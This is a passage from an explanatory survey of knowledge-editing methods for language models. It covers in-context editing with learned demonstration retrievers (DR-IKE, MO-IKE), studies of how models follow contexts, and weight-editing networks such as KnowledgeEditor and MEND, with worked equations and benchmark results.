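DR-IKE also needs a supply of similar facts to choose from. It improved reliability and generalization by only three or four points on zsRE and a dataset built from Wikidata, where facts resemble each other less than in CounterFact. The average similarity between a fact and its nearest neighbours was 0.40 and 0.45 in those datasets, compared with 0.57 in CounterFact. Someone who wants to correct a single fact may not have a collection of similar facts.

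### MO-IKE: rewarding protection as well

DR-IKE lowered specificity by 10 points on Llama and 11 on Gemini. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* attributes this to the reward, which depends only on the edited question. The retriever gets no reward for choosing a retain example that protects a neighbouring fact, but its reward falls if that example makes the edit fail. Training therefore leads the retriever to drop retain examples.

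The paper illustrates this with an edit that changes Ivan Ivanov-Vano's language from Russian to French. The model still answered "Russian" with IKE's prompt. It answered "French" with DR-IKE's prompt, which contained no retain examples, but it also gave French as the language of Vladimir Smirnov, whom the edit should not have affected. The example is somewhat extreme because DR-IKE's published procedure always keeps at least one retain example.

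The paper's own method, MO-IKE, treats building a prompt as a sequence of choices. At each step the retriever can add any remaining copy, update or retain demonstration, or stop. Each choice depends on the prompt so far, so the retriever controls the order and the mix of demonstrations as well as their number. When it stops, the language model answers the edited question, a rewording and a question about a neighbouring fact. The reward is

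$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{edit succeeds}] - \lambda_1 \mathbf{1}[\text{rewording fails}] - \lambda_2 \mathbf{1}[\text{neighbour fails}]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and both weights $\lambda$ are 1. Suppose a prompt moves the Louvre to Rome under both wordings but moves the Eiffel Tower too. DR-IKE would give it the full reward of 1, while MO-IKE gives it $1 - 0 - 1 = 0$. A prompt that changes nothing scores $0 - 1 - 0 = -1$, so the retriever can't do well by protecting neighbours and giving up on the edit.

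For each training edit, MO-IKE samples eight prompts and compares their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the eight rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the eight rewards}}$$

It then makes the choices behind prompts with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those behind prompts with a negative one less probable.

On Llama 3.2 3B, averaged over five training runs, MO-IKE scored higher than DR-IKE on reliability (91.1% versus 87.1%) and specificity (63.4% versus 41.0%), but slightly lower on generalization (77.7% versus 79.1%). The paper also reports results on the same model with one or both penalties removed. These come from a separate comparison on 300 edits, so the full method's scores there differ from the averages above.

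| Method on Llama 3.2 3B | Reliability | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 78.0 | 68.0 | 52.0 |
| DR-IKE | 85.0 | 77.0 | 34.7 |
| MO-IKE, no penalties | 91.3 | 77.0 | 50.0 |
| MO-IKE, rewording penalty only | 92.0 | 79.0 | 52.0 |
| MO-IKE, neighbour penalty only | 86.0 | 71.0 | 57.7 |
| MO-IKE, both penalties | 92.0 | 79.0 | 57.7 |

These figures only partly support the paper's diagnosis. Like DR-IKE, MO-IKE without penalties rewards only edit success, yet its specificity is 15 points higher. Adding the penalties raises specificity by less than eight more points. Most of the gain over DR-IKE must therefore come from other changes, such as letting the retriever choose among all three kinds of demonstration. Compared with IKE, which involves no training, the full method improves specificity by just under six points.

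The neighbour penalty alone lowered reliability and generalization, as expected if protection and editing compete. Specificity stayed at 57.7% when that penalty was made 100 times heavier in the full method. The team interprets this low ceiling as a limit of in-context learning itself, which better examples would not remove.

Results on the newer Qwen3 4B support the same conclusion. With IKE's fixed prompt, reliability was 98.7% and generalization 94.7%, so the model nearly always gave the new fact, even when the query was reworded. The main difficulty with this model is confining the edit to its scope. IKE's specificity was only 46.3%, and MO-IKE raised it to 53.0%.

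### How much the order matters

In the 2023 study of IKE, *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, choosing the demonstrations at random lowered specificity by 32 points, while shuffling them lowered it by only two. Nafee and colleagues likewise found that their model's outputs mostly stayed stable when they shuffled the context. When they ranked all the retain examples without dropping any, specificity did not change on either of two models, though reliability rose by five points on one and nine on the other.

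The MO-IKE results suggest that order has a larger effect. Randomly shuffled prompts scored 77% to 91% on reliability, 70% to 74% on generalization and 52% to 60% on specificity, while MO-IKE's own prompts scored 96.0%, 88.3% and 60.0%. The paper does not specify whether the shuffled prompts contained the same demonstrations that MO-IKE had chosen, so the gap may reflect the choice of demonstrations as well as their order. The spread between shuffles is better evidence that order matters. The 2023 study gives only one score for random order, which can't be used to measure how much good and bad orders differ. Repeating the edit itself two, four or eight times in the prompt did not help, and reliability stayed between 76.7% and 79.3%.

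*Order Matters* (2025) studied the effect of example order in ordinary in-context learning, on tasks such as classification and text generation. Accuracy varied by about 2.0 percentage points when the order changed and by 2.3 when the examples changed. The two effects were closest in classification, while in open-ended generation the choice of examples mattered 46% more than their order. The gap between the two effects is much larger for IKE, probably because its examples also have to show the model which prompts the edit should not affect.

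### Which contexts models follow

Several general studies of context use suggest why small changes in an editing prompt could matter, although none of them tested edits. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) changed only the label in front of a statement. They put the same false statement, "The answer is (B)" with the text of that option, before each of 500 multiple-choice questions under different labels. Without the statement, GPT-5.5 answered 85.4% of the questions correctly.

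| Label before the false statement | GPT-5.5 gave the false answer |
|---|---|
| "Instruction:" | 95.6% |
| "Reference:" | 80.2% |
| No label | 72.4% |
| "Example:" | 11.4% |

"Example:" had the lowest adoption rate in all four models they tested. The effect does not seem to come from single keywords. When the team placed a statement labelled "Reference:" inside a frame labelled "Example:", GPT-5.5 adopted it in 28.2% of cases, compared with 82.6% in the same test when "Reference:" stood alone. On arithmetic problems, where the model had to work out the answer, it almost never adopted the false answer. IKE's template also uses a label, "New Fact:", so scores measured with it may not carry over to a system that introduces edits with other words.

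Training also gives models preferences for certain kinds of text. Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, compared Llama and OLMo models at successive stages of instruction training, which teaches a model to answer requests. They measured how well each feature of a context distinguished the contexts a model followed from those it did not. In the stage where models imitate sample answers, all four models became more inclined to follow contexts that were short and fluent and that shared many words with the question. Their accuracy did not improve as these preferences grew, which suggests that the models had learned a shortcut for judging relevance.

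The next stage trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. It largely undid the preferences in Llama 3.2 1B, but it strengthened the preference for shared words in Llama 3.1 8B. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. The preferred responses were closer in wording to the question than the rejected ones were, and this gap was wider in the larger model's data. The pattern was less consistent when the models checked claims instead of answering questions.

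A preference for shared words could help explain why in-context edits fail on paraphrases. "The Louvre is in the city of Rome" shares most of its words with the exact request, but few with "Where would I go to see the *Mona Lisa*'s museum?" Testing this would require varying an edit's wording while keeping the demonstrations fixed, which Wangsajaya and colleagues did not do.

A context can also influence a model without changing its answer. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, developed a score for how far a context $c$ moves the model's probabilities for a question $q$ towards a target distribution $\sigma$:

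$$\text{score} = W\big(P(\cdot \mid q), \sigma\big) - W\big(P(\cdot \mid c, q), \sigma\big)$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability between answers. In the simplest version, with a single target answer $a^*$, the score is just the rise in that answer's probability:

$$\text{score} = P(a^* \mid c, q) - P(a^* \mid q)$$

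If an editing prompt raises "Rome" from 1% to 40% while "Paris" falls from 90% to 50%, the score is 0.39, although the most probable answer is still "Paris". When Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B false statements about countries' official languages, some statements had high scores even though the model's answer did not match them. Such an edit is usually counted as a failure, but a slightly different prompt might make it succeed.

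The score also showed an effect of position. The team gave Qwen2.5 models ten reviews of a film, nine positive and one negative, and asked for a rating. The negative review shifted the probabilities more when it came at the beginning or end of the list than in the middle. The ratings did not show this pattern, so an experiment that records only final answers could miss part of the effect.

### Edits from ordinary text and large stores

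Most editing tests supply each new fact as a single sentence. In *AKEW*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested more realistic sources by giving the same fact as a sentence, a passage of ordinary text, or a set of triples that ChatGPT had extracted from that passage. ChatGPT also wrote the passages for CounterFact, while those for WikiUpdate, a new dataset of real changes, came from Wikipedia. The team ran IKE with one edit at a time, and then with all the edits in a store from which IKE had to retrieve the right one.

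| IKE's accuracy on the edited fact | Sentence | Passage | Extracted triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CounterFact, one edit | 89.6 | 74.2 | 47.1 |
| GPT-J, CounterFact, all edits | 89.5 | 73.5 | 47.0 |
| GPT-J, WikiUpdate, one edit | 99.1 | 76.1 | 29.4 |
| GPT-J, WikiUpdate, all edits | 98.4 | 62.0 | 25.9 |
| Mistral 7B, WikiUpdate, one edit | 100.0 | 92.3 | 27.0 |
| Mistral 7B, WikiUpdate, all edits | 99.3 | 73.2 | 23.3 |

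Passages make the edit harder even when the model receives the right one, because the new fact is surrounded by many other details. On CounterFact, the larger store made almost no difference, so the failures came from how the model used the text. On WikiUpdate, the search failed much more often with passages than with sentences, and accuracy dropped by another 14 points in GPT-J and 19 in Mistral. For example, a question about the head of government of the United Kingdom has to match a passage that begins as a biography of Rishi Sunak. Mistral's high score with single passages may be partly due to its training data, which covers the period of the updates.

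Extracting triples made IKE perform worse. One passage produces several triples, and the search can return the wrong one, such as Sunak's date of birth instead of his office. Each additional search adds a chance of error. MeLLo, a method that splits a complex question into simpler ones and searches the store for each, answered 29.1% of such questions correctly on GPT-J with one edit at a time, but 15.0% with all edits in the store. These are all older models, and Wu and colleagues did not test paraphrases or neighbouring facts.

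A retriever built for general question answering doesn't solve the problem of scope either. The MO-IKE paper tested one, RAG-RL, on CounterFact with Qwen2.5 7B. Reliability was 83.0%, but specificity was only 8.0%, compared with 60.0% specificity for MO-IKE. Such retrievers are trained to find text that helps answer a question, so they aren't rewarded for choosing examples that protect neighbouring facts.

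Despite these weaknesses, retrieval can work better than changing the weights when there are many edits. In *WikiBigEdit* (2025), which tested large batches of real updates to Wikidata, retrieval outperformed every weight-editing method and answered the edited questions almost perfectly. But its accuracy on older updates declined with each large new batch, even though the earlier facts were still stored.

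## Networks trained to rewrite a model's weights

An edit stored in the weights takes up no space in the prompt and doesn't have to be retrieved. Once a model has been edited to place the Louvre in Rome, it gives that answer in every conversation. Fine-tuning can make such an edit, but the edit often fails when the question is reworded, or changes unrelated answers. In 2021, two teams each tried to fix this by training an editor network to correct the weight change that fine-tuning would make.

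### Why training on one example overfits

Fine-tuning changes the weights to reduce a loss. For an edit with prompt $x$ and new answer $y$, the loss is

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

The loss $L$ is 4.6 when "Rome" has a probability of 1% and 0.1 when it has 90%. The gradient shows how fast $L$ would rise if each weight increased, and a training step moves all the weights a little in the opposite direction.

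The loss depends on a single prompt, while even a small language model has around a hundred million weights, so many different weight changes would make "Rome" probable after "The Louvre is in the city of". Some would make "Rome" more probable after almost any prompt, and others only after this exact wording. The loss can be equally low for all of them, so it does not favor a change that updates the Louvre's location and no other fact.

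In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) fine-tuned BERT-base, a small model they used to classify claims as true or false, to reverse its labels for selected claims. Fine-tuning only the first layer reversed the label for every edited claim, but for only 42% of rewordings. Fine-tuning all layers raised the success rate on rewordings to 96%, but also changed 13% of the labels for other claims.

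Even a small change to a model's weights can have a large effect on its output, so limiting the size of the change isn't enough to prevent side effects. When De Cao and colleagues trained an editor network with such a limit, over half of the model's other answers changed. Mitchell and colleagues penalised changes to other answers directly when fine-tuning GPT-J, using examples from a training set. This slightly reduced damage to unrelated text, but the edit success rate dropped from 80% to 36%.

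### KnowledgeEditor

KnowledgeEditor, the editor network from De Cao and colleagues, adjusts the fine-tuning gradient $\nabla_W L$ for each weight matrix $W$ in four steps.

1. An LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token after another, turns the question, the model's current answer and the new answer into a single vector.
2. Five small networks turn this vector into four further vectors and a number $\eta$.
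3. The four vectors form two matrices, a scale $A$ and an offset $B$.
4. The weight change is

$$\Delta W = \sigma(\eta)\,\big(A \odot \nabla_W L + B\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of $A$. The function $\sigma$ turns $\eta$ into a number between 0 and 1, so the editor can leave a matrix almost unchanged. De Cao and colleagues also tried a version without the gradient, but it trained far too slowly.

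The editor trains on many practice edits, learning to make the new answer more probable within a limit on how much the model's probabilities for other inputs can change. The team lowered this limit by a fifth whenever the editor succeeded on more than 90% of validation edits. The training data can include rewordings of the prompts, but the finished editor needs only one prompt per edit.

| Task and method | Edit succeeds | Rewordings follow | Other answers stay the same |
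|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking, fine-tuning one layer | 100 | 42.2 | 99.4 |
| Fact-checking, fine-tuning all layers | 100 | 95.6 | 87.0 |
| Fact-checking, KnowledgeEditor | 98.8 | 82.7 | 98.1 |
| Fact-checking, KnowledgeEditor trained with rewordings | 98.5 | 95.3 | 98.6 |
| Questions, fine-tuning one layer | 98.7 | 89.9 | 91.4 |
| Questions, fine-tuning all layers | 100 | 97.8 | 67.6 |
| Questions, KnowledgeEditor | 94.7 | 86.5 | 98.7 |
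| Questions, KnowledgeEditor trained with rewordings | 94.1 | 91.2 | 98.6 |

The question-answering model was BART-base, with 139 million weights. In fact-checking, adding rewordings to the training data removed over 70% of the failures on rewordings without changing more of the model's other answers.

KnowledgeEditor did not work on larger models. In tests by Mitchell and colleagues, its edit success was 1% on GPT-J and 4% on T5-XXL, a question-answering model with 11 billion weights. They suggest that learning to turn text into changes to individual weights is hard. They also point out that $A$ and $B$ each consist of just two vectors, however much information the edit contains.

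### MEND works on two vectors instead of a matrix

MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) takes the gradient as its input. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights, and its gradient has one entry for each. Even a linear editor that took in the whole gradient and output only two vectors would need two trillion weights. Mitchell and colleagues used the structure of the gradient to make the editor much smaller.

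Take a single layer and a single token. The layer receives a vector $u$ and computes $z = Wu$, so that

$$z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\, u_j$$

Let $\delta_i = \partial L / \partial z_i$ be the error signal, which measures how much the loss would change if output $z_i$ changed. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, already produces it. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects only the output $z_i$, and it does so in proportion to $u_j$. The chain rule therefore gives

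$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\, u_j, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \nabla_W L = \delta u^\top$$

This is an outer product, a matrix that contains every product of an entry of $\delta$ with an entry of $u$. For example, with $\delta = (2, -1)$ and $u = (1, 0.5)$,

$$\delta u^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ -1 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

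In the large layer, two vectors with 20,000 entries in total thus determine all 100 million entries of the gradient. For a text of several tokens, the gradient is the sum of one such product per token, and MEND transforms each product separately. The editor *HiEdit* (2026) still uses the same decomposition.

An edit with MEND works as follows.

1. The model processes the prompt and the new answer, and MEND stores the input $u$ of each layer it will edit.
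2. Backpropagation supplies the error signal $\delta$ for each of these layers.
3. MEND brings the entries of both vectors to a common scale, because their sizes can differ by several orders of magnitude.
4. The editor network $g$ turns them into two new vectors, $(\tilde u, \tilde\delta) = g(u, \delta)$.
5. MEND subtracts their outer products, summed over the tokens $t$, from the old weights:

$$\tilde W = W - \alpha \sum_t \tilde\delta_t\, \tilde u_t^\top$$

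Training also sets a separate step size $\alpha$ for each layer. An edit takes one such step, while Mitchell and colleagues allowed fine-tuning up to 100 steps.

The editor is a small network with one hidden layer and connections that add its inputs to its outputs. At the start of training it passes both vectors through unchanged, so it only has to learn how to improve on the ordinary gradient. On distilGPT-2, a model with 82 million weights, edit success was 0.86 with this starting point and 0.27 with a random one. Without the rescaling in step 3, edit success was 0.02.

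MEND uses one editor for all weight matrices of the same shape, with a few additional settings for each layer. In GPT-style models, it edits the MLPs of the last three layers, whereas ROME edits the MLP of one middle layer. Editing attention modules instead lowered MEND's success rate on GPT-J from 0.88 to 0.54.

### How the editor learns

Every training step uses an edit $(x_e, y_e)$, a rewording $x_e'$ with the new answer $y_e'$, and a randomly chosen prompt $x_{loc}$ that is very likely unrelated. MEND computes the edit from $x_e$ and $y_e$ alone, applies it, and then calculates two losses on the edited model:

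$$L_e = -\log p_{\tilde W}(y_e' \mid x_e')$$

$$L_{loc} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_W(\cdot \mid x_{loc}) \,\|\, p_{\tilde W}(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\big)$$

The first is low when the rewording leads to the new answer. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model's probabilities for the unrelated prompt are the same as before and grows as they move apart. The total loss is

$$L_{\text{MEND}} = 0.1\, L_e + L_{loc}$$

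If an edit gives "Rome" a probability of 50% on the reworded Louvre question, $L_e$ is 0.69 and adds 0.07 to the total loss. If the same edit lowers the probability of the right answer to a question about Messi's team from 90% to 50%, and one wrong answer holds the remaining probability both before and after the edit, $L_{loc}$ adds 0.37. Damage to an unrelated prompt can therefore increase the total loss far more than a half-successful edit does.

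The training step ends by adjusting the editor to reduce this loss. The original model's weights stay fixed, so preparing a model for MEND doesn't change its answers. An earlier method, Editable Neural Networks (ENN), trains the model itself to be easy to edit, which can alter its answers before anyone makes an edit. ENN also needs so much memory that Mitchell and colleagues could not run it on their largest models.

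### What an edit does to another prompt

The update formula also shows what happens to prompts that played no part in the edit. Suppose another prompt reaches the edited layer as the vector $u'$. For an edit with a single token, the layer's new output is

$$\tilde W u' = \big(W - \alpha\, \tilde\delta \tilde u^\top\big) u' = W u' - \alpha\, (\tilde u \cdot u')\, \tilde\delta$$

The first term, $Wu'$, is the old output, and the second is the shift that the edit causes. The shift has the same direction, $\tilde\delta$, for every prompt, but its size is proportional to the dot product $\tilde u \cdot u'$, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries.

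Ordinary training follows the same rule. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) describes a linear layer's output as its initial output plus the sum of the error signals from training, each weighted by the dot product of the current input and the training input that produced it. Researchers have known this since the 1960s. An input at right angles to every training input has a dot product of zero with each of them, so training does not change the layer's output for that input.

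Real layers have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Here the editor's vector is $\tilde u = (1, 0.5)$, and four prompts have the following inputs.

| Prompt | Input $u'$ | Dot product $\tilde u \cdot u'$ | Shift relative to the edit prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | (1, 0.5) | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.10 | 88% |
| Odd rewording | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35 | 28% |
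| Unrelated prompt | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.10 | 88% |

The paraphrase receives almost the full shift and will probably get the new answer, while the odd rewording receives little of it and may keep the old one. The unrelated prompt shifts exactly as much as the paraphrase, although the edit should not affect it. Missed rewordings and side effects depend on the same quantity. A larger step would not help, because it multiplies every shift by the same factor. Tripling $\alpha$ would raise the shift for the odd rewording to 1.05, but it would also raise the shift for the unrelated prompt to 3.30.

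The editor can change the pattern by choosing a different vector. In the table, $\tilde u$ equals the edit prompt's own input, as in a plain gradient step. With $\tilde u = (3.75, -5)$ instead, the edit prompt still scores 1.25, the paraphrase scores 1.375 and the unrelated prompt scores 0. But the odd rewording now scores −0.75, so the edit pushes it away from the new answer. In this example, any vector that gives the edit prompt a positive score and the unrelated prompt a score of 0 must give the odd rewording a negative score, because the unrelated prompt's input is the odd rewording's input plus 0.6 times the edit prompt's. A real layer's many dimensions leave more room to separate prompts, but the editor still has to learn which directions do so.

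The same shift can affect some answers more than others. A shift towards "Rome" may change an answer about another museum if the model had low confidence in it, but leave a high-confidence answer about a football team unchanged. The effect also depends on how later layers process the shift.

Two complications arise in practice. An edit usually has several tokens, so the shift is a sum over them, $-\alpha \sum_t (\tilde u_t \cdot u')\,\tilde\delta_t$, and its direction can vary from prompt to prompt. MEND also edits several layers, and a change in one alters the inputs of the next. If earlier edits have moved the input of a later layer from $u'$ to $u' + \Delta u'$, that layer's output becomes

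$$\tilde W (u' + \Delta u') = W u' + W \Delta u' - \alpha\, \big(\tilde u \cdot (u' + \Delta u')\big)\, \tilde\delta$$

The dot-product rule is still exact at each layer, but only for the input that layer actually receives. Dot products calculated from the unedited model therefore only approximate the total effect.

Locate-then-edit methods follow the same rule. ROME adds $\Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top$ to one of the model's weight matrices, where $k_*$ is the subject's key, $\Lambda$ is a vector based on the new value, and $C$ summarises the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text. For a prompt with key $k$, the layer's output therefore shifts along $\Lambda$ in proportion to $(C^{-1}k_*) \cdot k$. ROME computes $C^{-1}k_*$ from a formula, while MEND learns to produce the corresponding vector from training edits. AlphaEdit's projection makes the corresponding dot products zero for the keys it protects.

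### Results from 2021

Mitchell and colleagues defined edit success as the average accuracy on the edit prompt and its rewordings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion weights | GPT-J, 6 billion | T5-XL, 2.8 billion | T5-XXL, 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty for other changes | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
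| KnowledgeEditor | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| MEND | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The T5 models answered questions from zsRE, but the GPT scores don't measure factual edits. Each edit made a GPT model continue a Wikipedia passage with ten tokens that distilGPT-2 had written. The "rewording" was the same passage with up to half of it cut from the beginning. The 0.88 on GPT-J therefore shows that an edit can still work when the context is shortened, but not that it carries over to a reworded question.

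MEND's advantage over plain fine-tuning also varied between models. It was large on T5-XL but only 0.02 on T5-XXL. Fine-tuning did worst on the small distilGPT-2, with an edit success of 0.29.

Side effects appeared small. MEND raised GPT-J's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.031 on ordinary web text, while fine-tuning raised it by 0.125. On T5-XXL, accuracy on other questions fell by less than 0.001 with all four methods, but these questions were chosen at random, as in zsRE's specificity test.

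MEND can make many edits at once by computing the weight change for each edit separately and adding the changes together. Mitchell and colleagues tested this with BART-base on zsRE, training a new editor for each number of edits.

| Simultaneous edits | MEND, edit success | ENN, edit success | MEND, accuracy lost on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.005 |
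| 25 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.011 |
| 75 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.011 |
| 125 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.012 |

The dot-product rule likely explains the decline. With 125 edits, each prompt receives the shift meant for it and up to 124 others. Each of the others may be small, but together they can outweigh the intended shift.

### Mexico's vice president and other failures

In one example, Mitchell and colleagues used MEND to correct T5-small's answer for the president of Mexico from Enrique Peña Nieto to Andrés Manuel López Obrador. The edited model then also named López Obrador as the country's vice president. Its earlier answer had been wrong too, but the question was outside the edit scope, so the answer should not have changed.

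T5-large, with 770 million weights, made similar mistakes. After an edit that named Opel as the maker of the Astra, the model also attributed the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf to Opel. It still answered correctly for the Mustang, the Model S and the Wrangler. After an edit that credited *Thriller* to Michael Jackson, the model also credited him with AC/DC's *Back in Black*, but its answers for two other famous albums stayed correct.

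Some edits failed when the question was reworded. One edit was meant to make the model name the firm Skidmore, Owings & Merrill as the designer of the Burj Khalifa. The model did so when asked which firm was behind the building's design, but not when asked "What firm did the Burj Khalifa?" The second question is clumsy, like the odd rewording in the worked example.

A single edit can alter what a model says about other subjects and still fail to carry over to new prompts about the edited one. Meng and colleagues used MEND to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL. The edited model described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in medicine. Yet when it continued a sentence about Curie's collaborators, it wrote that he and the physicist Henri Becquerel discovered the neutron.

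These selected examples don't show how often such errors occur, but MEND's low generalization and specificity in the comparison with IKE suggest that both kinds are common.

### Training examples determine the edit scope

MEND learns which prompts are related to an edit from its training examples, which use rewordings as related prompts and randomly drawn prompts as unrelated ones, because its loss contains no general definition. Training on zsRE, whose rewordings are back-translated, mostly covers small changes in wording. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) replaced the rewordings with questions whose answers follow from the new fact, which made edits carry over to more such questions.

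Randomly drawn prompts rarely resemble the edit. If a training set has 150,000 questions and 15 of them are close to a given edit, such as questions about other Mexican offices, a random draw will pick one of those 15 about once in 10,000 draws. Almost every unrelated example will be about something else, such as a river or a television series.

The dot product shows why this gives weak protection. To keep $L_{loc}$ low, the editor must produce a vector $\tilde u$ that has small dot products with the inputs of typical unrelated prompts. A question about Mexico's vice president shares most of its words with the edit about the president, so their inputs are probably similar. Training seldom penalises the editor for shifting the output for such a question, but it rewards large shifts for rewordings of the edit, whose inputs may be just as similar to the edit's. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge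 that their unrelated examples are too easy and suggest harder ones as a possible remedy.

Meng and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 XL show that MEND's results depend strongly on its training data. They tested the original version, which its developers had trained on Wikipedia passages, and then trained separate versions on zsRE and CounterFact.

| Test | Training data | Rewordings | Specificity |
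|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | Wikipedia passages | 65.3 | 24.1 |
| zsRE | zsRE | 99.3 | 24.1 |
| CounterFact | Wikipedia passages | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| CounterFact | CounterFact | 97.0 | 5.5 |

The two benchmarks measure specificity differently, so only rows within the same benchmark are comparable. Training on the benchmark's own data nearly eliminated failures on rewordings on both. On zsRE this seemed to have no side effects, because its unrelated questions are also random. But on CounterFact the neighbourhood score fell from 37.9 to 5.5, as the trained editor changed the answer for almost every similar subject as well as the edited one. KnowledgeEditor showed the same pattern after training on CounterFact, scoring 95.8 on rewordings and 6.9 on neighbours.

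Training on harder unrelated examples helps only partly. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, trained KnowledgeEditor on pairs of facts about the same person, such as the chemist Mary Good's awards and her education, where correcting one should not affect the other. After an edit, the model kept 63.5% of its answers to random questions but only 47.9% of its answers about the same person. The same-person figure was 9.7 points higher than without these pairs in the training loss, but edits succeeded somewhat less often.

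In the same study, well-tuned fine-tuning beat the improved editor on edit success (98.1% against 87.6%). The editor struck a better balance between the goals, scoring higher on rewordings (80.7% against 68.8%) and on other facts about the person (47.9% against 41.5%).

Hase and colleagues also found that edits change a model's wrong answers more easily than its right ones. On zsRE, about 96% of the model's correct answers to other questions stayed the same after an edit, compared with about 75% of its incorrect ones. This may have contributed to the Mexico failure, since the model had already given a wrong name for the vice president. A test that measures only accuracy can therefore miss many side effects, because accuracy doesn't change when one wrong answer replaces another.

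To improve both generalization and specificity, *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) adds contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell similar examples from dissimilar ones.

Better training data may not be enough if the gradient lacks the necessary information. Mitchell and colleagues' 2022 SERAC paper argues that a network may use different weights for different inputs. The gradient for one prompt would then contain little information about a distant but related one. SERAC's classifier therefore uses the text of the edit and the question rather than gradients. Its training set includes hard negative examples, questions outside the edit's scope whose sentence vectors are close to the edit's. For instance, an edit about the type of the warship USS Lawrence is paired with the same question about USS Sumner.

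The classifier also depends on its training examples. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) tested SERAC on CounterFact and found that it preserved the model's behaviour on 89.3% of questions about neighbouring subjects, but on only 33.1% of unrelated questions about the edited subject. The classifier had probably learned to treat a matching subject as a sign that the edit applied. Adding negative examples to its training raised the score on unrelated questions about the edited subject to 63.4%.

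## What happens to editor networks after many edits

An editor network such as MEND trains on thousands of practice edits, each starting from the same unedited model. Once a real edit is kept, the next one applies to a model with different weights. Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023) observe in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning* that editors overfit to the model's present state and need retraining after a few updates. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, put the limit for editor networks at around 100 edits, compared with up to 5,000 for locate-then-edit methods.

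### How earlier edits change the editor's input

MEND computes its weight change from a layer's input $u$ and error signal $\delta$, and both depend on the model's weights. The input changes when an edit has altered any layer below. The error signal starts at the model's output and passes down through the layers above. At the output, its value for token $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = P(i) - \mathbf{1}[i = \text{target}]$$

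If the original model gives "Rome" a probability of 1% after the Louvre prompt, the value for "Rome" is −0.99. If earlier edits have moved several other landmarks to Rome, and over-editing has raised the probability of "Rome" to 60% for the Louvre too, the value is −0.40. The editor then receives a weaker signal for the same request than it would have received in training.

*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the gradients vary smoothly with the weights, the size of each weight change limits how far the average error signal can move. A small edit therefore causes little drift, but the drift from thousands of edits can add up.

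Drift also affects the step in which an editor brings its inputs to a common scale. Several newer methods keep updating the mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for this step as edits arrive:

$$\tilde z = \frac{z - m_t}{\sigma_t}, \qquad m_t = m_{t-1} + \frac{n_t}{N_t}\,(\bar z_t - m_{t-1})$$

Here $z$ contains both input vectors, $\bar z_t$ is the mean of the current batch, $n_t$ is the batch size and $N_t$ is the total so far. If 1,900 earlier examples average 2 and a new batch of 100 averages 4, the running mean moves to 2.1.

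*UltraEdit* (2025) tested how much updating the normalization statistics matters. Its method calculates the weight change directly from the normalized vectors, without a trained editor. After 20,000 zsRE edits, average reliability on three models was 84.5%. It fell to 36.2% without normalization and to 1.1% with the statistics frozen. Drift may not be the only reason frozen statistics did worse than no normalization, because statistics frozen early also rest on few examples.

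Ma and colleagues found that early edits can even help later ones. With running normalization, edits in the second half of a sequence worked better when they applied the first half than when they skipped it. They attribute this to better estimates of $m$ and $\sigma$ from the early edits.

### Editing in one batch or in sequence

In batch editing, the editor processes all requests on the same model and applies one combined weight change. In sequential editing, it applies each request to the model already changed by the previous edits. Many experiments combine the two, for example by applying 400 batches of 20 edits in a row. *EMSEdit* (2025), an editor that takes several steps per edit, uses different schemes for batch and sequential editing.

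Making all the edits in a single batch avoids drift, because the editor works only on the original model. But edits in the same batch can interfere with each other, which probably explains why MEND did worse with larger batches.

### How MALMEN merges a batch

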